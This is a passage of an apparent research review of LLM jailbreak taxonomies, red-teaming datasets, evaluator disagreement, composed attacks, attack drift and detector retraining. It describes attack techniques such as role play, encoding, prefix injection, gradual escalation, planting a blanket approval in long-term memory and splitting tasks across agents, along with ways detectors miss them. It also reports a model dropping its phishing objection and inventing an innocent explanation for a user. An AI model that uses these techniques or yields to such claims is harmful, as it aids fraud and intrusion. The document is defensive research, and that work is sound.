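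The competition's figures for the frequency of each technique are not very reliable. GPT-4 labelled the sample of 1,000 prompts, and its labels matched the researchers' about 75% of the time. The paper's text and the caption of its chart also give different techniques as the second most common, after plain instructions.

Success rates depend on which prompts are counted. Competitors succeeded with 83.2% of the prompts they formally submitted, but only 7.7% of those they tried in the competition's playground. Most people submit what already works, so the higher rate is a poor measure of how often a technique succeeds when someone first tries it.

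### Conversations by professional red-teamers

MHJ's red-teamers worked with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. Each had up to 30 minutes to make a defended model answer one of 240 HarmBench payloads. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the results.

On the three defences where the two could be compared, humans had a success rate 20 to 65 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined. The comparison isn't like for like, because the automated attacks had only one turn. About 92% of the humans' successes on HarmBench payloads took more than one turn, which suggests that collections of single prompts leave out much of what skilled attackers do.

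The seven categories are broad. "Request framing", for example, includes fiction, urgency and emotional appeals, which Giarrusso and colleagues divide among separate families. Red-teamers chose one dominant category for each conversation, even when they had combined several.

MHJ contains only successful attacks, so researchers can't use it to calculate how often each category of attack succeeds. A category could be common because it works well or because red-teamers tried it often. For safety and legal reasons, Li and colleagues also removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as well as the models' replies. Other researchers can't reassess the missing replies by a different standard.

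All the red-teamers were native English speakers from the United States or Canada, so the dataset is a poor guide to attacks in other languages. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) observed a more varied group of 92 participants from different fields writing jailbreaks.

### Benchmarks made of payloads

HarmBench and JailbreakBench do not categorise techniques. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote payloads that would break laws or widely held norms. They labelled each payload by harm category and by format, such as whether it came with an image. A HarmBench test covers only the techniques used by the attack methods that the tester chooses to run.

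JailbreakBench stores the prompts that attacks produce so that others can reuse them. Its first version contained prompts from PAIR, GCG, JailbreakChat, and a group of attacks that includes random search. The benchmark also pairs each harmful payload with a harmless request on the same topic, which helps show whether a defence refuses too many harmless requests.

These pairs test only part of the problem, because the harmless requests are plain questions. A detector that flagged every role play would raise no false alarms on them but could raise many on real traffic. Shen and colleagues found that most forum jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for role-playing games.

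The collections also share material. MHJ uses HarmBench's payloads, and 27% of JailbreakBench's payloads come from HarmBench or a related competition. JailbreakHub and JailbreakBench both contain prompts from JailbreakChat. If a developer trains a detector on one of these two and tests it on the other, some of the exploits may appear in both, so the test may overstate how well the detector catches new attacks.

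### What attackers' own logs show

People who write jailbreaks for a forum, a prize or a salary may not be typical of people who use AI to commit crimes. In August 2026 Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers' machines. The logs came from applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which record what users type. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

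Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, while others described the work as a security contest or part of a bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding.

In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail system wanted to send mail to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the plan was close to phishing, but dropped its objection when the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own website. It also invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other sources.

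These claims fit existing categories without much trouble. MHJ's red-teamers would probably have labelled them "request framing". Some of the other methods in the logs are harder to record in any of the five datasets:

- Attackers split a risky job across several sessions and files, so that no single conversation contained all of it.
- One attacker saved a statement in the model's long-term memory that all targets were approved in advance, so every later session started with the exploit already in place.
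- The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents and described the tasks in neutral language. No agent knew the whole objective.

JailbreakHub stores single prompts and MHJ stores single conversations. In either format, an attack split across sessions and stored files would look like a series of unrelated and mostly harmless requests. More records of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the dataset would have to link sessions and include the stored files.

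The Talos analysis is the closest of these sources to real criminal use, but it describes cases without giving the share of attackers who used each method. Attackers who leave their logs exposed may also be less careful than others, and perhaps less sophisticated. The cases mostly involve hacking and fraud, where the same request often has a legitimate use, so a claim of permission is much more believable than it would be in a request for help with a nerve agent.

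Talos also didn't test the same requests without the claims. Some might have succeeded anyway, in which case they weren't jailbreaks. In other cases the models refused, and one attacker responded by switching to a model without safety training, which requires no jailbreak.

Even so, the logs are a reason not to assume that a company will face the same mix of categories found in public datasets. A detector trained to recognise long DAN prompts may miss a short, false claim to own a server.

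### Why success rates depend on the evaluator

Papers often report how frequently each category of attack succeeds. When there are thousands of answers, an automated evaluator usually determines which ones count as successes. Early evaluators searched for refusal phrases, and newer ones typically use a language model to judge the answers.

The evaluators don't all apply the same standard. Suppose the flight instructor from the novel replies enthusiastically that he would love to help, but never explains how to fold the aeroplane. The evaluator from *JailbreakRadar*, by Chu and colleagues, can count a relevant answer as a success if it merely expresses willingness to provide the information. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing an answer is, so this reply would score low. The evaluator from *JailMeter* requires a complete answer and would count the reply as a failure.

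*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators in September 2026 on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 answers, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 and leaves out refusals, which makes it harder. Five of the evaluators need a general language model as a judge, and Mu used the same model for all five.

JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, matched the human labels most often on both datasets, with 92.3% agreement on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier was third, with 88.3% on JailbreakQR. The same team created JADES and JailbreakQR, which might have given JADES an advantage on that dataset, but it also led on JailMeter-Eva, which another team created.

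Accuracy can be misleading on JailMeter-Eva, because people labelled only 73 of the 330 answers as successes. An evaluator that rejected every answer would be right 77.9% of the time. F1 is more informative here. It combines precision, the share of reported successes that are real, with recall, the share of real successes that the evaluator finds. Together with the true success rate, precision and recall also determine the rate that an evaluator reports:

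reported success rate = true success rate × recall / precision.

The table shows the results several evaluators would give on JailMeter-Eva, calculated from the published scores. The rows with GPT-4o mini or Llama Guard come from *JailMeter*, and those with Qwen come from Mu. I-FSJ, the evaluator from an earlier attack paper, combines a search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard.

| Evaluator | Judge model | Reported success rate | Accuracy | F1 |
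|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 22% | – | – |
| I-FSJ | Llama Guard | 0% | 77.9% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | 8% | 80.9% | 37.5% |
| StrongREJECT | Qwen | 24% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| JailMeter | GPT-4o mini | 22% | 97.3% | 93.9% |
| JADES | Qwen | 23% | 95.2% | 89.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Qwen | 26% | 85.5% | 69.6% |
| JailbreakRadar | GPT-4o mini | 92% | 29.1% | 38.1% |

The same answers could therefore support a claim that attacks never succeed or that they nearly always do. StrongREJECT's rate tripled between the two studies, and the most obvious difference is the judge model. A paper that names its evaluator but not the judge model leaves out a detail that may greatly affect the reported rate.

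Even the ranking of evaluators can change between tests. Chao and colleagues compared six evaluators on 300 prompts and answers, using the majority vote of three experts as the standard. Llama 3 70B, with their own prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, GPT-4 90.3%, HarmBench's classifier 78.3% and a search for refusal phrases 56.0%. In Mu's tests, HarmBench's classifier did better than JailbreakBench's evaluator, but the data differed and Mu had replaced Llama 3 in JailbreakBench's evaluator with another model. The 2026 review that treats HarmBench as a standard still describes its classifier as comparable to GPT-4, though it was 12 points behind GPT-4 in Chao's test.

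Success rates also vary for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's standard. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the evaluator matched phrases, the length at which testers cut off a model's answer could change success rates by up to 30%.

Evaluator errors matter for a taxonomy mainly because they may fall unevenly across categories. JailbreakBench's evaluator labelled 85 attacks successful, close to the human total in the table, but about 30 of those labels were wrong, and it missed 18 real successes. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out overall, but they may not within each category.

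*JailMeter* reports that attacks which restate, split up or repeatedly optimise a request often drift away from the original meaning. The model then answers a different question, and a lenient evaluator counts this as a success. The success rates of feedback-based attacks such as PAIR may therefore be inflated compared with those of fixed templates.

Some of the 14% success rate that Chu and colleagues reported for feedback-based attacks under combined defences could therefore be drift. They used the evaluator listed at 92% in the table, although their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may have been more accurate than GPT-4o mini. The zeros for human-written jailbreaks are more reliable, because a lenient evaluator counts some failed attacks as successes but rarely misses real ones. Mu set out to check whether errors differ between attack families but gives only totals for each dataset, which are not enough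 to correct the published rates for individual categories.

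## Attacks that combine several techniques

Composition is the use of two or more techniques in one prompt or across the turns of one conversation. For example, the user who cast the model as a flight instructor in a novel might also forbid the instructor to refuse and use Base64 to encode the question about folding. That prompt would combine role play, refusal suppression and encoding.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests 28 jailbreaks. Experienced red-teamers developed most of them while attacking deployed safeguards. Some use one technique and others combine several, and 19 put both the request and the answer in a cipher. A taxonomy that classified those 19 only as encoding attacks would omit any other techniques they used.

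An attacker can also spread the parts over a conversation, for instance by setting up the role play in one turn and sending the encoded question in the next. Gradual escalation is harder to classify. The attacker begins with innocent questions and makes each one slightly more harmful than the last, so no single turn contains the whole technique. Giarrusso and colleagues count this as one technique, which they call incremental poisoning. In *JailBound*, "multi-turn shaping" is one possible part of a combined attack, so the same conversation can count as a combined attack in one scheme but not in the other.

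### Three ways to label a combination

The table applies three labelling rules to the Base64 prompt with the flight instructor.

| Rule | Label for the prompt | Role plays it counts | Combinations it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant mechanism | Whichever of the three techniques the annotator thinks matters most | Those where role play seems dominant | None |
| Hybrid category | Hybrid | Those that use nothing else | All, without their parts |
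| Several labels | Role play, refusal suppression, encoding | All | All, with their parts but not their arrangement |

Under the dominant-mechanism rule, which the survey by Xu and colleagues uses, the category counts add up to the number of attacks. But the rule requires annotators to judge what caused an attack to succeed, usually from the text alone. A researcher could check that judgment by removing one technique at a time. If the model refuses whenever any of the three is missing, all three were necessary, and there is no correct way to choose one as dominant.

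The last of *JailBound*'s nine attack types is "Compositional / Hybrid Attacks". A language model assigns each prompt exactly one type, so the hybrid label doesn't record which techniques a prompt combines. *JailBound* also uses these labels to train a second model to write attacks of a requested type, and the hybrid label doesn't tell that model which techniques to combine. It's also unclear when a prompt counts as a hybrid. The paper's example of persuasion is a prompt from someone who claims to be writing a compliance report, which would also fit its "scenario nesting" type.

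A hybrid category can also distort trends. Suppose that 50 of every 100 attacks use role play in each of two years, but the number that combine it with another technique rises from 10 to 40. The role-play category would shrink from 40 attacks to 10, although attackers use role play as much as before. A developer who trusted those numbers might remove role-play examples from a detector's training data.

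Using several labels avoids this, but a plain list of labels still doesn't show how the parts fit together. A prompt with only the question encoded gets the same three labels as a fully encoded one, but a prompt classifier can read the role play in the first and can't read any of the second without decoding it.

Timm and colleagues keep more of this information by giving each technique a role. A "core strategy" carries the payload, an "augmentation" such as a persona strengthens the attack, a "transformation" changes the form of the text, and a "follow-up" comes after the model's first answer. They also record which part of the input each technique affects, such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or faked earlier turns.

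### Listing parts and listing combinations

A taxonomy could instead give every combination its own category. Peláez-González and colleagues do this inside their "mixed" category, and it works because they have only three causes, which form three pairs and one triple. With 50 techniques, about the number that Giarrusso and colleagues counted in October 2025, the totals are much larger:

- pairs: 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225
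- triples: 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600
- combinations of any size, including single techniques: 2^50 − 1, or about 1.1 quadrillion

With 100 test prompts for each technique or combination, testing 50 techniques individually takes 5,000 prompts, testing every pair takes 122,500, and testing every triple takes 1.96 million. These totals don't include the different ways of ordering or arranging the techniques within a combination.

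Fifty labels are enough to describe all of these combinations. Testing 50 techniques is enough for a defender only if the results for individual techniques predict the results for combinations well. The experiment by Timm and colleagues gives some evidence on this. It uses 67 techniques: 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups. Each prompt can include at most one transformation, because models often can't parse text that has been through several, but this still leaves hundreds of millions of valid combinations.

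The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of techniques. Because the techniques varied independently, they could compare the success rates of prompts with and without a given technique, and so estimate every technique's effect from the same 1,000 prompts. Some techniques made almost no difference or lowered the success rate, so adding more techniques doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger. But because the method averages over everything else in the prompt, it could miss a technique that helps only when combined with one particular other technique.

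An experienced red-teamer then built another 500 combinations from the same list, leaving out techniques that seemed likely to underperform. The researchers called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five harm categories, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the red-teamer |
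|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok and Gemini, choosing the right parts raised the share of universal jailbreaks at least twelvefold without any new technique. The expert's choices mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of model and harm category, the success rates of the expert's attacks and the random ones had a rank correlation of 0.93. For these attacks at least, a defender who knew which parts work could have predicted much about which combinations to worry about.

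### What students combined, and what worked

Giarrusso and colleagues collected data on how people combine techniques when they choose their own. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English. The students had nine tasks, such as eliciting biased or dangerous text. Three tasks involved getting the model to break or reveal its system prompt's instructions, which is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking.

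The researchers collected 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts each. They labelled the conversations by hand and allowed several labels per conversation. The attack succeeded in 185 conversations, or 13.6%.

Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of conversations. The most common techniques in combined attacks were role play (331 times), telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions (244) and giving the request an innocent context such as research (240). The most common techniques were not the most successful:

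| Attack | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6% |
| Trigger phrases alone | 41 | 12 | 29% |
| Incremental poisoning alone | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Dictating the answer's opening (prefix injection) | about 61 | 19 | 31% |
| Prefix injection plus pairing a harmful goal with a legitimate one | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| DAN prompts, which combine fiction with conflicting goals | 22 | 7 | 32% |

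The fifth row shows the most effective pair that the researchers found, but that pair did no better than prefix injection in general. Excluding those 20 conversations, prefix injection succeeded in 13 of about 41, or 32%. The two techniques that worked best alone also did about as well as DAN.

This is weak evidence that combining techniques doesn't help. Six successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate from 15% to 52%. Students also chose their own techniques, and if they added more after a refusal, combinations would be concentrated in the hardest conversations and look less effective than they are. The tasks differed in difficulty, and one had a success rate of 48%.

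The target was also a single small model, so the ranking may not hold for frontier models. Encoding had the lowest success rate of the seven families, at 9.4%, perhaps because a model of this size often can't read encoded text. Most of the red-team jailbreaks for frontier models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used ciphers.

Allowing only one label per conversation would have discarded at least 1,042 of the 2,296 family labels, or 45%, because at most 1,254 conversations used any technique. A hybrid category for combined attacks would have hidden about four in five uses of the innocent-context technique, which students used alone 51 times.

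When an attack has several labels, it is hard to tell which technique made it work. The successes listed for the different families add up to far more than 185, because a successful conversation is counted once for every family in it. The success rate for role play therefore includes attacks that may have worked because of something else.

When an attack relied mainly on a trigger that a program had found, the researchers made an exception to this scheme's rule and labelled the attack "automatic" instead of giving it a family. The extended version of the paper treats automated generation as a separate dimension from the seven families, so a complete record would include both.

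Language models may also be poor at assigning all these labels. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques used in 91 successful jailbreak conversations. Even with the taxonomy in its instructions, it found on average only 26% of the family labels and 20% of the more specific ones. It did better at deciding whether the user was attempting a jailbreak, recognising 78% of attempts with the taxonomy and 66% without it. The test included no harmless conversations, so it gives no false-positive rate. Newer models may name techniques more reliably, but a model can recognise an attack without identifying every technique in it.

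### Training on combinations from chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to collect jailbreak techniques from real use and recombine them for safety training. It used about 17,000 user prompts from two public collections of chat logs. OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the conversations, and each prompt had drawn a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model.

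The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 techniques. GPT-4 then separated the payload from the rest of each prompt in the full set and named every technique it could find, including any outside the 35. It found 105,438 instances, or about six per prompt. The researchers grouped GPT-4's definitions by similarity of meaning into 5,688 clusters.

Both numbers depend heavily on the method. Six may be an overcount, because GPT-4 also found about two techniques per prompt in public safety-training sets that the researchers considered insufficiently adversarial. A looser similarity threshold would have produced fewer clusters. If every cluster were a separate technique, there would be 16 million possible pairs of techniques.

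To create training data, the researchers had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen techniques. They also wrote harmless prompts in the same style, to teach a model not to refuse every prompt that looked like a jailbreak. They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different parts of the data. The first three columns of results show how often attacks succeeded, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

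| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | DAN prompts | New combined attacks | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Combined prompts, harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Combined prompts, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

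Training on combined attacks protected the model almost completely from new ones made in the same way, but training on plain requests barely helped. The DAN prompts are a harder test because they came from a different source, and their success rate still fell from 66% to 14%. When the harmless lookalikes were left out of training, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in the style of the attacks.

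The ablation omits the most important comparison here, a model trained on one technique at a time. Every rewritten prompt contained at least two techniques, so the results can't show whether examples of the separate techniques would have been enough.

Jiang and colleagues also used the combinations as attacks. On GPT-4, the combinations had a success rate of 79.9%, almost the same as the 78.6% for PAIR, the automated rewriting attack. The gap was larger when they required several different successful prompts for the same request. Averaged over targets of one to five distinct successes in 30 tries, the rates were 60.1% for the combinations and 44.9% for PAIR. In this test, recombination mainly produced more variety, which is a problem for any detector that relies on resemblance to past examples.

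### Do detectors catch new combinations of familiar techniques?

A direct test would be to train a detector on prompts that each use one technique, then run it on prompts that combine two of those techniques. The test set would also need harmless prompts that combine the same pairs, to measure false positives. This differs from a held-out-category test, in which the detector has never seen one of the techniques.

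Combining techniques could make an attack easier or harder to detect. A prompt with three recognisable techniques gives a classifier three chances to flag it. But one technique may hide the others, as encoding does, or each part may look harmless on its own.

*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) tests the smallest version of Prompt Guard, a classifier with 22 million parameters, on simple and composed prompts. The classifier tended to classify composed prompts as harmless when they involved planting a backdoor, cracking passwords or gaining extra access rights on a computer, but it flagged most of those involving malware or data theft. Because its performance depended so much on the type of harm, it may have been reacting partly to the wording of the payload. The researchers also used a finished product and did not control which techniques appeared in its training data, so its misses could come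 from an unfamiliar technique as easily as from an unfamiliar combination.

The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more encouraging, because Timm and colleagues adapted most of their techniques from public sources that the developers could also read. However, they tested each model together with its safeguards, so the results don't show whether a detector in particular was responsible. Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations is also statistically compatible with up to 0.4% of combinations being universal jailbreaks, which would be 400,000 in a space of 100 million.

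### Is most novelty recombination?

The first premise of the case for taxonomies was that most new attacks belong to known categories or combine them. The results for Grok and Gemini show that recombining known techniques is enough to jailbreak some frontier models. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search with their tools costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which leaves attackers targeting these models little reason to invent new techniques.

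But an experiment that builds every attack from a list of known parts can only find recombinations, so it can't measure what share of the attacks people invent are recombinations. Measuring that would take a sample of new attacks collected over time.

The answer would also depend on how loosely the parts are defined. Almost any attack fits one of the three causes used by Peláez-González and colleagues, or a mixture of them, whereas a slight variation can count as a new technique when there are 5,688 clusters. Jiang and colleagues list "cloaking harm in humor" among the techniques that nobody had systematically documented, but a taxonomy from the same year by Yu and colleagues has a "joking pretext" pattern. If annotators can choose any subset of 50 broad labels, they will nearly always find one that seems to fit, so a fit is poor evidence that the attack contains nothing new.

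Researchers could test the claim by freezing the definitions on a certain date and having several annotators independently label attacks that appear later, marking any part that no label covers. Someone who had seen only the labels would then write new prompts from them. If those prompts consistently failed where the original succeeded, the labels probably left out something essential. The prompts might also fail because the writer lacked skill, so the researchers should run the same test on older attacks known to be combinations. The claim would be false if a large share of new attacks failed the test while the older ones passed.

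Even a claim that survived might not help a defender much. The attacker in the Talos logs who stored a blanket approval in the model's long-term memory used an ordinary claim of permission, so a scheme that sorts by wording would classify the attack as a known technique in a new place. A detector that reads one session at a time would miss the attacker storing that approval. Timm and colleagues record where each technique enters the input, but they would have to add memory that persists between sessions to their list of places.

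## How attacks change over time

Attacks can change in three ways:

- A known prompt becomes more or less popular. If the flight-instructor prompt spreads on a forum, role play makes up a larger share of attacks, although nobody has written anything new.
- Attackers find new wording within a category, for example by replacing the flight instructor with a ship's captain.
- Someone invents a technique that no existing category describes.

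Only a new kind of technique requires a change to the taxonomy, but other changes in attacks can also lower a detector's true positive rate (TPR). Suppose a detector catches 99% of role plays and 60% of encoded requests. If role plays make up 90% of attacks and encoded requests the other 10%, its TPR is 95.1%. If the two become equally common, its TPR falls to 79.5%, even though the detector hasn't changed. A falling TPR therefore doesn't by itself show that attackers have invented a new technique.

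Malware researchers call this kind of ageing "concept drift". As *Trident* (2026), a malware-detection paper, describes it, the samples a classifier receives gradually stop resembling its training data. The usual remedy is to have experts label recent samples and then retrain the classifier, which works but is slow and expensive.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

In April 2025, Piet and colleagues published a dataset for measuring drift in jailbreaks. It has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

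Most of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic. The researchers recovered 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on prompts, and took 76 exploits from them. They drew ten exploits for each day. In about half the draws, they imitated novices by favouring prompts with more net votes, and in the rest they imitated experienced users by favouring prompts whose votes were rising fastest. This produced about 3,000 jailbreaks, and the other 900 came from the researchers' audit of JailbreakHub. Nearly every jailbreak got its own payload so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising them. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations.

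The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data and did not update it afterward. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

That decline probably reflects both changes in the popularity of exploits and new wording. The simulated votes made some exploits more common and others less so, while newly popular exploits kept entering the data. Piet and colleagues don't report a detection rate for each exploit, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed. With those rates, someone could hold the mix of exploits constant and see how much of the decline remained.

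### Retraining a detector on its own labels

To avoid paying people to label new prompts every week, the researchers tried self-training:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives during the next week.
3. The researchers add those prompts to the training data and treat the detector's labels as correct.
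4. They train a new detector on everything collected so far and use it for the following week.

The last three steps repeat every week without further human labelling. Over the whole period, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the fixed detector caught 95.8%. Weekly retraining with the correct label for every prompt did no better than self-training.

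Self-training works when attacks change slowly. A slightly reworded role play is close enough to older ones for the detector to flag it. Once it is in the training data, the next detector can recognise prompts that differ a little more from the older ones. But an attack that the detector misses enters the training data labelled as harmless, and retraining teaches the next detector to let it through.

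The detector therefore has to be good from the start. The table shows TPRs at an FPR of 0.3% because the self-trained detector that began with only one week of human labels couldn't reach 0.1%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining interval | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
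| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

When a detector started with one week of labelled data, self-training it every month or two gained almost nothing. Infrequent retraining mattered much less when the detector started with a full month of labelled data. With monthly retraining, that detector still caught 99.7% of attacks in the dataset's last month, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

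Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining only on the prompts that the detector was least sure about. Retraining on the least certain tenth gave a TPR of 96.8% at a 1% FPR, lower than the 98.0% without retraining. The detector probably mislabels those prompts most often, so selecting them concentrates its mistakes in the training data. Self-training also lowered the TPR slightly, from 96.4% to 95.6%, when the researchers trained only the Llama model's final classification layer. They ran each variation once, so differences of about a percentage point may be noise.

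A company that used self-training might not notice when the training went wrong, because the detector's new labels would still match its past ones. To check, the company would need people to label a small random sample of recent traffic now and then.

### Attacks missing from the training data

People wrote nearly all the exploits in the dataset. For a harder test, the researchers generated attacks with GCG, a search method that produces strings of nonsense, and AutoDAN, another automated method. They combined each of 24 GCG exploits and 32 AutoDAN exploits with 50 payloads. About three-quarters of these prompts drew a harmful response from Mistral-7B, a small open model.

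The self-trained detector caught only 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN ones. The researchers didn't test whether further self-training would help, but it might well make detection worse. If these prompts had arrived as ordinary traffic, the detector would have added most of them to its training data as harmless.

The AutoDAN result is odd. For this test, Piet and colleagues cite an attack that mutates human-written jailbreaks. Those prompts should have resembled the detector's training data, which included human-written jailbreaks, and Prompt Guard stopped the same attack completely in tests by Chu and colleagues. But Piet and colleagues describe their AutoDAN exploits as suffixes, which would fit a different attack of the same name that they cite elsewhere in the paper. The GCG result is easier to interpret because GCG's nonsense strings look nothing like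 the training data.

### Testing what a prompt does

The same researchers built a second system, active monitoring, for attacks that don't resemble earlier ones. It relies on the fact that a reusable exploit should work with other payloads too. The monitor checks this in four steps:

1. It runs the model's response through OpenAI's moderation tool and goes on only if the tool flags the response as harmful.
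2. It asks GPT-4o mini to separate the payload from the rest of the prompt. In a test on other jailbreaks, GPT-4o mini did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. It replaces the payload with each of ten known harmful requests and sends the ten new prompts to Mistral-7B. The researchers chose requests that the model refuses when someone asks them plainly.
4. It counts the types of harm in the ten responses and flags the original prompt if there are at least five.

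The monitor counts types of harm rather than harmful responses because some prompts make the model ignore the new payload. For example, a long explicit story might lead the model to continue the story all ten times. Those responses would all contain the same type of harm, so the score would be one.

| Attacks | Self-trained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Successful GCG prompts | 14% | 79% |
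| Successful AutoDAN prompts | 10% | 51% |
| All jailbreak attempts in the dataset, at a 1% FPR | 99.8% | 81.5% |

The monitor did much worse than the detector on familiar attacks, partly because it ignores failed attempts. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks in the dataset that produced a harmful response. Most of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts it missed got through because GPT-4o mini couldn't isolate the exploit when part of the prompt was nonsense.

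Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data. They thought its 1% FPR might be too high for it to label training data without supervision. Running the monitor on every prompt that the detector had passed raised the TPR from 99.8% to 99.9% and the FPR from 1% to 1.1%. The TPR gain was tiny because the detector had already caught nearly every attack in this dataset. It would probably be larger on traffic with more unfamiliar attacks.

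The monitor misses jailbreaks that work with only one payload. It may also fail when an attacker writes the question in a cipher, because there may be no separate exploit to test and a small model like Mistral-7B may be unable to read the cipher. The monitor also acts only after the model has produced a harmful response. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) instead uses a statistical alarm that detects shifts in the overall mix of attacks without determining whether any one prompt succeeded.

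### Is change still that slow?

Self-training depends on attacks drifting slowly, and this dataset may understate how fast they drift. The roughly 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat repeat 76 exploits, so each exploit appears about 40 times on average, each time with a different payload. Once the detector has labelled a few copies of an exploit correctly, it can easily label the rest.

The researchers also left out attacks that take several turns and single-purpose jailbreaks, both of which might change at a different speed. They assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. *Trident* cites evidence that malware developers do adapt, often submitting early versions of their programs to public scanning tools and changing the code until nothing flags it. Someone writing jailbreaks could do the same with any chatbot that reveals when it has blocked a prompt.

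Some evidence suggests that ordinary users change slowly. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) measured features such as vocabulary, readability and compressibility in more than two million conversations. They studied trends over time only in WildChat, because the other collections lacked timestamps or covered too short a period. Users' messages there became neither more complex nor more toxic. The average change in complexity had an effect size of −0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers treat anything smaller than 0.15 in either direction as negligible.

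Creo and colleagues conclude that there is no escalating arms race, but their measures can't support that conclusion about techniques. They count a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rates the user's messages as toxic. A polite or encoded request for help with malware could therefore count as a normal conversation. If users switched from role play to another technique with equally complex wording, the measures wouldn't detect the change.

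Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of them, kept its commercial detector up to date. Over two months in the spring of 2026, the company found 15 threats that required an update, or about one every four days. Of the six that the paper details, three are harm categories that the detector had never learned, such as help with gambling. The paper calls the other three novel jailbreak techniques: role play, rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and disguising it in mathematical symbols.

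Role play was not a new technique in 2026, and the original detector caught 97.4% of the harmful role plays in the company's test set. But it also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones, and most role plays are harmless. The update cut that false positive rate to 1.7% and barely changed the true positive rate.

The original detector did worse on the other two techniques. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 72.7% on classical Chinese and 58.0% on mathematical symbols. Updates raised both to about 97%. An annotator could reasonably put both techniques in the encoding and obfuscation family of Giarrusso and colleagues, so the detector had trouble with attacks that the taxonomy could already classify. The automated system failed to fix only one threat, an attack in a language with little training data. That technique is also old, and Chu and colleagues had already tested it with requests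 in Zulu.

These examples fit the premise that most new attacks belong to known categories, but they are evidence against the premise that a detector trained on those categories will catch new attacks. However, Sangfor selected the six threats, and its traffic may not resemble anyone else's.

Unlike self-training, Sangfor's method has a person confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and the system retrains the detector. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when the company did it by hand. Ming and colleagues kept the human check because it makes the system harder to poison with bad labels.

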